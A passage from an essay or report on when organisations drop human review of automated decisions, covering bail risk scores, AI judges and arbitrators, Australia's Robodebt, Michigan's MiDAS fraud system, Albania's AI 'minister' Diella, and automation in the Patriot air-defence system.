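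The government is responding to budget pressure rather than competition from other insurers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) estimates that waste makes up a quarter of US health spending. But it pays the technology companies based on how much they save by stopping payment for unnecessary or uncovered services, as Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS to add prior authorization for traditional Medicare services* reports. The companies must also meet performance targets, which could discourage careless refusals if the targets measure such refusals well.

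In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF expects the model to have only a modest effect in its first year, because the selected services make up a small share of Medicare's spending and most of that is for skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds. If CMS extends the model to more services, many more patients will depend on clinicians whose reviews can reduce the income of the company running the model.

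## Judges, bail and arbitration

A public court gains nothing by ruling for one side, whereas a health insurer saves money when nobody corrects a wrongful refusal. Courts also face little competition, because litigants usually cannot take their case elsewhere. If competition is what removes human deciders, judges should be among the last to be replaced. Bail is a good test because the decision resembles a lending decision, in which someone reads a file and predicts whether a person will keep a promise. Courts kept their judges even though a well-known study estimated that a machine could make this prediction much better.

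After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, or require money as bail. Defendants who are too poor to pay often wait in jail, according to *Psychological AI*.

### What a bail score predicts

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. One of the best-known scores in American courts, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), combines nine factors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these scores, explains that the PSA's weights appear to be regression weights rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The PSA is therefore about as simple as the equation that outperformed the car lender's underwriters. COMPAS, a commercial score, uses more than 130 variables that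 its owner does not disclose.

Researchers often measure a score's accuracy by how likely it is to rank a defendant who later got into trouble above one who did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six bail scores, including the PSA and COMPAS, in which the figure ranged from 64% to 73%. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS predicted no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience. But unlike judges, those workers learned after each guess whether they were right. In studies without such feedback, people did considerably worse.

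### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

The car lender could compare people with a machine because it assigned applications at random and saw how the loans turned out. A court sees outcomes only for the defendants it releases, so it never learns whether those it jails would have come back for trial. This is called the selective labels problem.

One remedy is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, but this assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, and a judge jails 20 of them because of something they said in court. Eight of the 80 released defendants, or 10%, miss their court date. The same rate predicts two missed dates among the 20 in jail, when perhaps ten of them would have missed theirs. An algorithm that uses only the files would then seem able to release all 100 people with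 only two more missed dates, because the calculation leaves out what the judge learned in court.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues avoided much of this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) by using the records of hundreds of thousands of defendants in New York City, where chance largely determines which judge hears a case and some judges release many more people than others. They trained an algorithm that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

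Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Cases are assigned at random, so the two groups of 100 should be alike. The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers count those ten as jailed. That leaves 80 released defendants to compare with the strict judge's 80, and there are records of what all of them did. If eight of the algorithm's 80 missed court and ten of the strict judge's did, the algorithm chose better. The comparison can't cover people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions for them.

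They estimated that releasing defendants according to the algorithm's ranking could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, so the 24.7% is not an estimate of the fall in offenses such as robbery.

The judges had most trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, instead of starting with the riskiest people whom lenient judges released. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of something minor and jailed low-risk people accused of something serious. Even a model that Kleinberg and colleagues trained only to imitate the judges did better than the judges, presumably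 because it applied their usual habits more consistently.

### Why courts kept their judges

Courts have reason to hesitate, since these gains came from a simulation and most courts use much simpler scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning tool in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They also describe a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the PSA alone made more errors than judges alone. Following it would have meant imposing cash bail too often on people who then stayed out of trouble.

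Another reason is that a prediction doesn't settle how much risk to accept. A lender can keep lending as long as the expected profit is positive, but a court must weigh one person's months in jail against another person's chance of becoming a victim. The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges value, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Using an algorithm where those mistakes occurred improved the results, but whether it should replace judges in every case depended on how one valued release against crime. A legislature could choose the acceptable level of risk once and let a program apply it, which weakens this defence of judges.

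Incentives probably matter more than either reason. A court loses very little by ignoring evidence that a machine predicts better, because the county pays for the jail, the defendant loses his freedom, and victims suffer the crimes. If a judge's decision costs society $500 more than the algorithm's would, but the court bears only 1% of that, *s·h* in the formula for the net cost of review is $5. The car lender, by contrast, bore the whole loss from its underwriters' decisions.

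Officials also have a reason to avoid responsibility for an algorithm. If a released defendant kills someone, the public may blame whoever approved the release. Without a judge, that would be the officials who bought the program. Nobody finds out when the program jails someone who would have been harmless if released.

A county under budget pressure to spend less on its jail can keep its judges, give them a score and hope they use it. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) point out in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that algorithms of some kind are already common in criminal justice.

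### What judges do with the scores

In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk score to help judges identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, found that judges frequently departed from its recommendations. A defendant's age, marital status and employment helped predict departures toward leniency. Black defendants received longer sentences relative to the recommendations, which may reflect racial bias.

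Whether these overrides improved decisions depends on whether the measure is imprisonment or reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that always following the tool would have led to shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending. The estimate is tentative because it assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.

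The first randomised field trial, by Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, avoids some of these difficulties. It covered 1,891 cases, and judges received the PSA's recommendation in only some of them. They followed it 70% of the time, but were about as likely as judges without it to be too lenient with people who reoffended or too harsh with people who did not. Judges could follow the recommendation that often without it having a measurable effect if they would have made most of the same decisions anyway. Judges alone made fewer errors than the PSA alone, so following it every time would probably have made decisions worse on this measure.

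Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, as measured by misconduct before trial. These judges paid more attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although these hardly predict misconduct. Information outside the score can therefore improve a decision, as soft information did for some loan officers, but only if the judge can tell which parts of it matter.

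Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had modest effects at most. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found a more favourable result, with the odds of imprisonment falling by 37%. At that rate, a court that had been jailing half of defendants would jail about 39%. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the randomised trial deserves more weight.

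These studies also show little sign of automation bias. In Virginia, the tool's influence on judges weakened over time, whereas the radiologists looking for lung clots rejected their software's warnings less often as time went on. Human review in these courts is more than a formality, which also helps explain why the scores have changed so little.

### Why accuracy may not be enough

Even if a program clearly outperformed judges and a court had reason to care, many people would object that a judgment needs legitimacy. A bank that refuses a loan needs nothing further from the applicant, but a court may need the loser to pay damages, give up a home or go to prison, and it can't use force against everyone. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites research showing that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair. If people stopped accepting judgments,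 the money saved on judges might go to enforcement.

The argument for human judges is also moral. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that each side's right to present evidence and reasoned arguments distinguishes a court. On his view, a machine that can't respond to reasons can't judge a case, however accurate it is. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, argues that a hearing respects people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. The Nation (2026) similarly objects that robot judges compute rather than deliberate, so they cannot give people the experience of being heard.

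The loser also needs reasons, to understand the decision and to appeal against it. Someone must also be accountable for it. An appeal court can criticise a judge by name, and voters or officials can sometimes remove one, but a program has no career or reputation to lose. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* adds that a judge needs a conscience to recognise when the legally correct result is unacceptable and look for a lawful way to avoid it. The article concedes that conscience doesn't matter in most cases, though one that looks routine can turn out to need it.

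Human judges don't always meet these standards. Under American trademark law, courts are supposed to weigh as many as 13 factors when deciding whether two brands are confusingly similar, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research suggesting that just two determine the result. Researchers also found that simple rules predicted bail decisions well in two British courts. If the stated reasons are not the real ones, a program whose steps can be read might give the losing party a more accurate explanation. Still, a judge's written reasons are useful even when they omit what really moved the judge, because an appeal court can test them and lawyers can rely on them in later cases.

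Accountability doesn't necessarily require a human to make the decision. A court could make a named official answerable for the program's results, as an airline is for its autopilot. That might not satisfy someone who thinks a prisoner is owed a human judge, but it would partly answer the practical objection.

### Whether people find human judges fairer

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested part of this argument on 1,710 Americans in 2020 and another 5,086 in 2021. Each participant read a story about a man named John who loses a case. In the first experiment, John wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The second used only the bail story. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision process was understandable. Participants then rated the fairness of the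 procedure from 1 to 7.

| Change in the procedure | Effect on rating, first experiment | Effect on rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is understandable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, offering a hearing raised participants' ratings by about half the gap between human and machine, and so did offering an understandable decision. Participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as highly as a human judge who offered neither.

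But a hearing improved the ratings of human judges by about as much, so the gap remains if both courts offer one. It closes only if the machine court offers something the human court does not. This could happen, because judges have limited time and a program could give everyone a hearing at little cost.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also examined why participants preferred humans. Beliefs about accuracy explained about 29% of the gap, and beliefs about thoroughness about 27%. Beliefs about whether the decider understood John's perspective explained 12%, and beliefs about whether John had a chance to speak explained only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers couldn't check in the experiment. If the estimates are roughly right, much of the preference for human judges could fade as machines became demonstrably more accurate. Greater accuracy would be harder to demonstrate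 for prison sentences than for bail predictions, because nobody can check afterwards what the correct sentence was.

The kind of case mattered more than who decided it. In the first experiment, participants gave the human arbitrator who refused John's refund an average rating of about 3.6, and the algorithm that gave him the maximum prison sentence about 4.4. Perhaps they thought John deserved his money back, or disliked the purchase terms that forced him into arbitration. Participants had nothing at stake, and rating a story as unfair is very different from refusing to obey a court. These experiments are therefore better evidence of attitudes than of whether people who lose real cases would comply.

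Most proposals for AI in courts keep a human who can reject the machine's recommendation. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the fairness gap between human and AI judges, even if the reviewer did very little. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people viewed decisions by a human and an AI together much like purely human ones.

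Reviews in the experiment were either thorough or brief, according to NJB's seminar announcement, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. If the public accepts a brief review as readily as a thorough one, a court under budget pressure can keep its legitimacy with a judge who does little more than sign. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call this risk "human-washing". The need for legitimacy therefore seems much more likely to keep a judge in the process than to make the judge review cases carefully, although a scandal about careless judges might change people's minds.

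### Arbitration and the AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court. The parties agree by contract that an arbitrator will settle their dispute, and courts will usually enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award. Companies can choose among arbitration organisations when they write a contract, so these organisations compete on cost, speed and reputation. Once a dispute has started, a party generally can't leave without the other's agreement. Consumers often have little choice, because the seller writes the arbitration clause into its standard terms, as in the story about John's camera.

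Arbitration also rests on consent, so two companies that chose an AI arbitrator have little ground to complain afterwards that a machine was involved. A defendant, by contrast, never agreed to the court that jails him. If competition drives automation and consent makes it easier to accept, arbitration should automate before public courts do.

On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, says this is the first time a major arbitration organisation has let parties choose an AI arbitrator. Both sides must opt in, and the case must have begun after the launch. A single human arbitrator typically handles such small disputes for a fixed fee, according to Evenchik, Brauer and Martin (2025) in *AAA-ICDR®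 Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*.

The AI described in *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) reads the submissions, identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award. It does much more than a bail score, which gives the judge one prediction and leaves the decision to the judge. But the draft is only a recommendation. A human arbitrator reviews its reasoning and accuracy before the award becomes final, so the organisation has formally kept its human decider.

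The American Arbitration Association (2025) advertises cost savings of at least 35% and time savings of 20–25% from its AI tool. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not produced its first award by March 2026, so these figures can't come from finished cases. Much of any cost saving would presumably come from paying human arbitrators for fewer hours. An arbitrator who has fewer paid hours and starts from a finished draft has a strong incentive to accept the draft, so genuine review could become nominal.

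The slow start may be partly because both parties must opt in. Suppose a builder owes a subcontractor $40,000. The subcontractor wants a quick award, while the builder may prefer a slow process so it can keep the money longer. Companies would find it easier to agree on an AI arbitrator when they sign the contract, before either knows who will owe money, but those contracts will take time to produce disputes. Quinn Emanuel expects the association to extend the tool to other kinds of cases later in 2026.

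### Whether the competitive part is moving first

Arbitration was the first to let AI draft the whole decision. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* describes the drafting tool as a response to market demand for speed and lower costs, which fits the prediction drawn from finance. The best-known counterexample, from Estonia's public courts, is doubtful. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia wrote that the country was building a system to decide claims under €7,000, but its justice ministry said in 2022 that it was not developing a robot judge.

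Public courts, however, have used algorithms far more than arbitration has. *Psychological AI* reports that American courts have consulted COMPAS for more than a million defendants, while the AI arbitrator had produced no awards after four months. Courts adopted risk scores without competitive pressure and kept their judges. The arbitration association may have introduced its AI arbitrator because it competes for customers, but it has also kept a human, and there is no sign yet that rivals without an AI arbitrator are losing business.

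Competition in arbitration also differs from competition in lending because an award has no outcome measure comparable to profit, and the losing side will often think the award was wrong. Customers can easily compare fees and waiting times, so arbitration organisations have a strong incentive to cut human hours whether or not the awards get better. Two construction companies can protect themselves by refusing to opt in to AI arbitration. A consumer would have less protection if sellers could write it into their standard terms, because the seller would choose the cheaper process and the consumer would be bound by the award.

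## Government benefits and political office

A construction company can refuse to use an AI arbitrator, but someone who loses a job usually has only one agency to ask for unemployment benefit, and that agency saves money when a claimant gives up in frustration. This lack of competition did not protect human review in Australia or the US state of Michigan. In the 2010s, both stopped having officials check demands for money from benefit claimants, and both then made false demands on a huge scale.

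### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had a record of their earnings for the year. From 2015, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services looked for people whose two records didn't match. It then averaged each person's yearly total, assuming they had earned the same amount every fortnight (Information Age, 2023).

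Suppose a student works full time from July to December, earns A$26,000 and claims no benefits. In January she stops work, starts a course and begins receiving a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$200 in a fortnight. (The real rules were more complicated.) She correctly reports zero income for the next 13 fortnights and gets the full A$500 each time.

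Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the tax year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. At that income her benefit would have been A$100. The department concludes that it overpaid her by A$400 a fortnight and demands A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

Averaging works for someone with the same job and hours all year, but many people on benefits have irregular work. An expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry points out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

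Before Robodebt, the department also compared tax and benefit records, but an officer investigated a mismatch and could ask the employer for payslips before deciding whether the person owed anything. Under Robodebt, the department left that work to the claimant. It sent a letter asking for an explanation, sometimes about income from as far back as 2010. If the claimant didn't supply better evidence, the software could calculate a debt from the average without an officer looking at the case. The department went from handling about 20,000 cases a year to starting as many as 20,000 a week. The cost of review had similarly limited how many small claims the health insurer Cigna could refuse.

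The minister proposed the scheme in 2015 as a budget measure to save money, according to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. That year's budget included expected savings of about A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Three years of warnings

Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. Oversight agencies held several inquiries in the meantime. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says a tribunal also rejected income averaging in many cases. A claimant who won there could have a debt cancelled, but the department kept using the method on everyone else.

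Through Robodebt, the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or almost A$2,000 each on average. After a court ruled against the scheme in 2019, the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, which included refunds and cancelled debts. The scheme therefore lost the government money, but the government recorded the loss five years after it had budgeted for the savings.

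The Labor party promised a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, before it won the 2022 election. The commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in his statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The report's preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), criticises how rushed the scheme was and how little interest officials took in whether it was lawful. It also describes dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Mothers told the commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

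The scheme's errors were visible within about two years, sooner than some of the car lender's bad loans, so slow feedback can't explain why the scheme lasted so long. But unlike the lender, which lost money on its mistakes, the department collected money through its errors.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for claimants who had obtained benefits by fraud. The state later admitted that it had failed to have a human check the computer's conclusions and had automatically imposed large fines, according to Bridge Michigan (2024).

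By August 2015 MiDAS had flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that an initial state review found a 93% error rate. The rate for the whole system may be lower, because about 30,000 accusations were still unaudited in late 2016, according to the blog Boing Boing (2016). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says about 40,000 people were falsely accused. If that total covers the same cases, somewhat under 80% of the accusations were false.

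The lawsuit that the State of Michigan (2022) settled alleged that the state took money from the accused without due process, including wages and tax refunds. Bridge Michigan reported that one woman declared bankruptcy and that an electrician was told he owed $13,000.

Michigan restored human review faster than Australia did. Boing Boing reports that, ahead of a critical report by the state's auditor general, the agency began requiring employees to check fraud findings before issuing them. If so, the agency responded to the prospect of an audit after failing to respond to tens of thousands of wrongly accused claimants.

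Compensation took much longer. Claimants sued in 2015, and the state fought them for seven years. In the summer of 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that they could receive money for the harm, and in October the state agreed to pay $20 million, compared with the $52 million it had paid for the software. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began. The settlement comes to $500 for each person falsely accused, although Michigan Public (2022) reports that some of them could not claim a share.

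The agency kept MiDAS but restored human review. Between January 2020 and December 2022, the agency recorded 300,000 referrals for suspected fraud and closed 99.9% of them after manual review, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. But it had about 800,000 open fraud investigations at the end of that period, and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent. But an honest claimant whose review never finishes is not much better off than one who was refused, and the delay does the agency little harm.

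### Savings in place of competition

Budget pressure pushed these governments to automate, as competition pushes lenders. In Australia, the commission's preface describes public servants going to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Michigan wanted MiDAS to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the Ford School. Boing Boing reports that fines from the false accusations built up in a fund, which the legislature used to help balance the state budget.

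In the formula for the net cost of review, *s*, the organisation's share of the harm, was in effect below zero for the agencies, as it was for the health insurers. For each average false debt an officer caught, the Australian department would have paid some wages and lost almost A$2,000 from its results. Review would have avoided a potentially large liability, *p*, but officials could disregard that liability until a court ruled against them.

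In principle, a minister can ease budget pressure by accepting lower savings. But once a budget includes those savings, a minister who restores human review has to find the money elsewhere or admit a mistake.

Claimants could not hurt the agency by leaving it. They had to rely on tribunals, courts, auditors and voters, who eventually stopped the automated decisions. These remedies are slow, partly because a claimant with a debt of A$2,000 rarely has the money or energy for a major lawsuit. They also depend on someone noticing that thousands of separate complaints have the same cause.

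Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS was advanced AI. Robodebt's central error was a division sum, and MiDAS compared records and applied rules. A modern system might have detected that the student's job ended in December and requested her payslips. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often today's AI would make such errors.

The incentive does carry over from finance. But these two agencies replaced people with software that decided badly, because it was cheap and its mistakes brought in money. Based on finance, we would have expected people to lose their role once machines decided better than they did. Better AI would produce fewer false debts, but an agency that profits from errors has little reason to pay for it or to look for the errors that remain.

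Courts face budget pressure too, but they kept their judges. Unlike a benefits agency, a court doesn't normally save money by ruling against someone, and a defendant often has a lawyer in the room, while a benefit claimant may get only a letter. Robodebt and MiDAS are famous because they failed badly, so they can show that an agency without competitors may drop human review, but not how often agencies do.

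### Albania's AI minister

Benefit decisions have right answers. The student either owed A$5,200 or she didn't. Many decisions in political office don't have a right answer because they are choices between values.

Public procurement, in which a government buys goods and services from companies, contains both kinds of decision. Suppose two companies bid to build a school. Company A scores 100 for price and 70 for quality, and company B scores 80 for price and 90 for quality. If price counts for 60% of the total, A wins by 88 points to 84. If it counts for 40%, B wins by 86 to 82. Software can do the sums and check whether a company has paid its taxes, but past tenders can't show how much a town should care about quality. A machine could be better than a minister at following the chosen weights, but no outcome measure would prove it better at choosing them.

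In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for procurement. Diella had been a digital assistant on the government's website for public services. Rama said tenders had been "removed from the hands of ministers" and would be free of corruption, according to MercoPress (2025).

The reason for this was corruption, not competition or a tight budget. Albania wants to join the European Union, which expects it to fight corruption, and Rama calls it a country of cousins, where everyone knows someone. A machine appealed because it takes no bribes, the advantage Kulveit and colleagues describe. But whoever controls the software could still favour a friend by changing the weights or the list of companies that qualify.

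That worry soon had a concrete basis. Anti-corruption prosecutors placed the head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest, along with her deputy, in a case that includes accusations of rigging public tenders (El País, *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate*, 2026). The case doesn't show that anyone manipulated Diella. In February 2026, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses sued the government, saying she had never agreed to that use (Shehu, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026).

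Diella never legally became a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and that the president's decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had any real part in decisions, and an IT specialist told DW that it was "just a chatbot". Rama said that the government was not delegating final decisions, according to El País, but that is hard to reconcile with taking decisions on tenders away from ministers.

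Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or facilitated fraud. Albania's Constitutional Court partly answered this in a decision on 8 October 2026, which it published in full on 9 November. Diella is a data-processing platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The official who holds the legal power to act remains accountable for anything done through AI, 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) reports. A public official is therefore still accountable for a contract award, even if Diella ranks the bids.

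The court also said that technology can't create, transfer or replace public powers, and that institutions using AI must ensure human oversight. But it rejected the opposition's request to strike down the decrees, mainly because they set no general rules and the 39 members of parliament who brought the case had no standing to raise a dispute over powers. Two judges would have struck down the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

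On 17 November 2026 Rama attended the presentation of a new model for centralised procurement, as Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reported. The government's account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says that technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions. Diella would collect a company's details from more than 40 public registers, so the company would no longer have to gather documents. It would also oversee the technical specifications and the evaluation of bids. But Rama said the government was only now ready to start building the system.

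He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. Fourteen months after Rama said that humans no longer handled bids, his government was promising both human decisions and manual checks.

Albania's experience is weak evidence about what a capable AI minister would do, since as far as outsiders can tell, Diella hasn't decided anything important. It does show that the need for legitimacy, which helps keep human judges in court, also applies to ministers. Voters can't remove software that awards contracts badly, only the prime minister responsible for it. But an official who approves whichever bid Diella ranks first would satisfy the court's accountability rule, at least on paper, without exercising much judgement.

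### New rules on human review

In the United States, Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building stronger rules for public agencies, including lists of the AI systems in use, impact assessments and requirements for human review, according to Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. An agency that could once choose whether to keep a human reviewer may now have to keep one.

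Spatola doubts that this is enough. In his experiments, people came to rely more on AI when it gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors when its advice turned wrong. An agency that buys AI to save time will tend to prefer direct answers and will probably give its staff a target for closing cases. Spatola suggests testing whether officials can still spot the system's failures after long use. It would be harder to meet that requirement with just a signature than to meet a rule that someone must review each case.

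The United Kingdom has moved mostly in the other direction. Its data protection law had followed the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows such decisions more generally, if the organisation informs the people affected and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, which matter for disability benefits. Public agencies could already automate decisions when a law authorised it, so the change is probably larger for companies.

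The Act is stricter in one respect, because it counts a decision as solely automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in it. Adding an official who only signs the decision should therefore not let an agency avoid the safeguards. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, which could strengthen or weaken this test.

Overall, the Act loosens the requirement, because it relies more on review after the decision, when the person affected asks for it. Robodebt shows the weakness of that approach. Many people challenged their debts and won, but those who didn't understand the letter or couldn't find old payslips were left with a false debt. Review before a demand goes out also protects people who never complain.

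The Australian commission's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Key findings of the robodebt inquiry*. Such a body could look across thousands of cases for patterns that a claimant, or an officer with one file, cannot see. It would also need to cover simple software. The EU's AI Act generally excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so a benefits agency could repeat Robodebt's averaging without using anything that the Act defines as AI.

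## Military targeting and nuclear command

Armies, unlike benefits agencies, have rivals, but they often appear on lists of fields with weak competition because most of them spend most years not fighting. An army loses no customers when it makes bad decisions in peacetime, and people may not notice them, but in combat a decision that comes a minute late can get people killed.

The American Patriot air-defence system illustrates how rarely armies get the chance to correct mistakes in war. The US Army fielded it in January 1984 and first fired it in combat in 1991, at Iraqi Scud missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that the Army left that war confident in the system's automatic mode, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, warned against relying on that mode in a 1992 paper, to no effect. The next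 test came in 2003, when Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. In those 12 years, a car lender would have seen the results of many thousands of loans.

The Pentagon is trying to learn sooner which autonomous systems work. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it plans to open the command by October 2027 and that the head of the project is a former energy trader at Goldman Sachs. He and his deputy promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems they expand and which they cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Trading firms choose among their models in a similar way. But a contest between two drones can't show what human review contributes unless someone flies the same drone with and without a person approving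 its targets.

Even a real battle can be a misleading guide to who will win a war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, where English longbows beat a larger French army in 1415, but Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

### Seconds to stop a missile

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies whatever the radar detects, but fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify an object.

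Some Iraqi missiles reached their targets in three to four minutes and others in six to seven, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The crew has less time, because the radar must first find the missile and the interceptor must then reach it. Hawley considers the process too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each step, and expects that many missiles arriving together would overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. The prediction drawn from finance fits this case well, because an army that insists on approving each interceptor launch will lose people whom a faster army would have saved.

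In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units fired at all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. But the units also shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%.

### What supervision meant in 2003

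Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the British inquiry suspected a power failure had disabled the aircraft's identification signal, but also blamed Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement and training. The American inquiry found that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in what they saw as self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

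Commanders then wanted another check before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Radar interference soon produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But only standby was preventing the system from firing, so an interceptor launched at once. It found no missile where the computer had predicted one, and its seeker locked on to the F-18.

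Even a low error rate in Patriot's software could have led to this. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were actually millions of chances for error, because about 60 Patriot units could each observe the same aircraft.

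The crews were poorly prepared to catch such errors. The Army had trained them to trust the software, and after 1991 it had cut both their training and the experience it required of them. Hawley argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. The US military already had a rule requiring "positive human control", but in Hawley's experience people thought little more than a "warm body" at the controls was enough to satisfy it. Human review was nominal even though mistakes harmed the reviewers' own side.

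The Air Force, which had authority over Patriot, then forbade the units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This does not fit the prediction, because the military restored human review in the middle of a war. Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a missile could land before approval arrived. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done.

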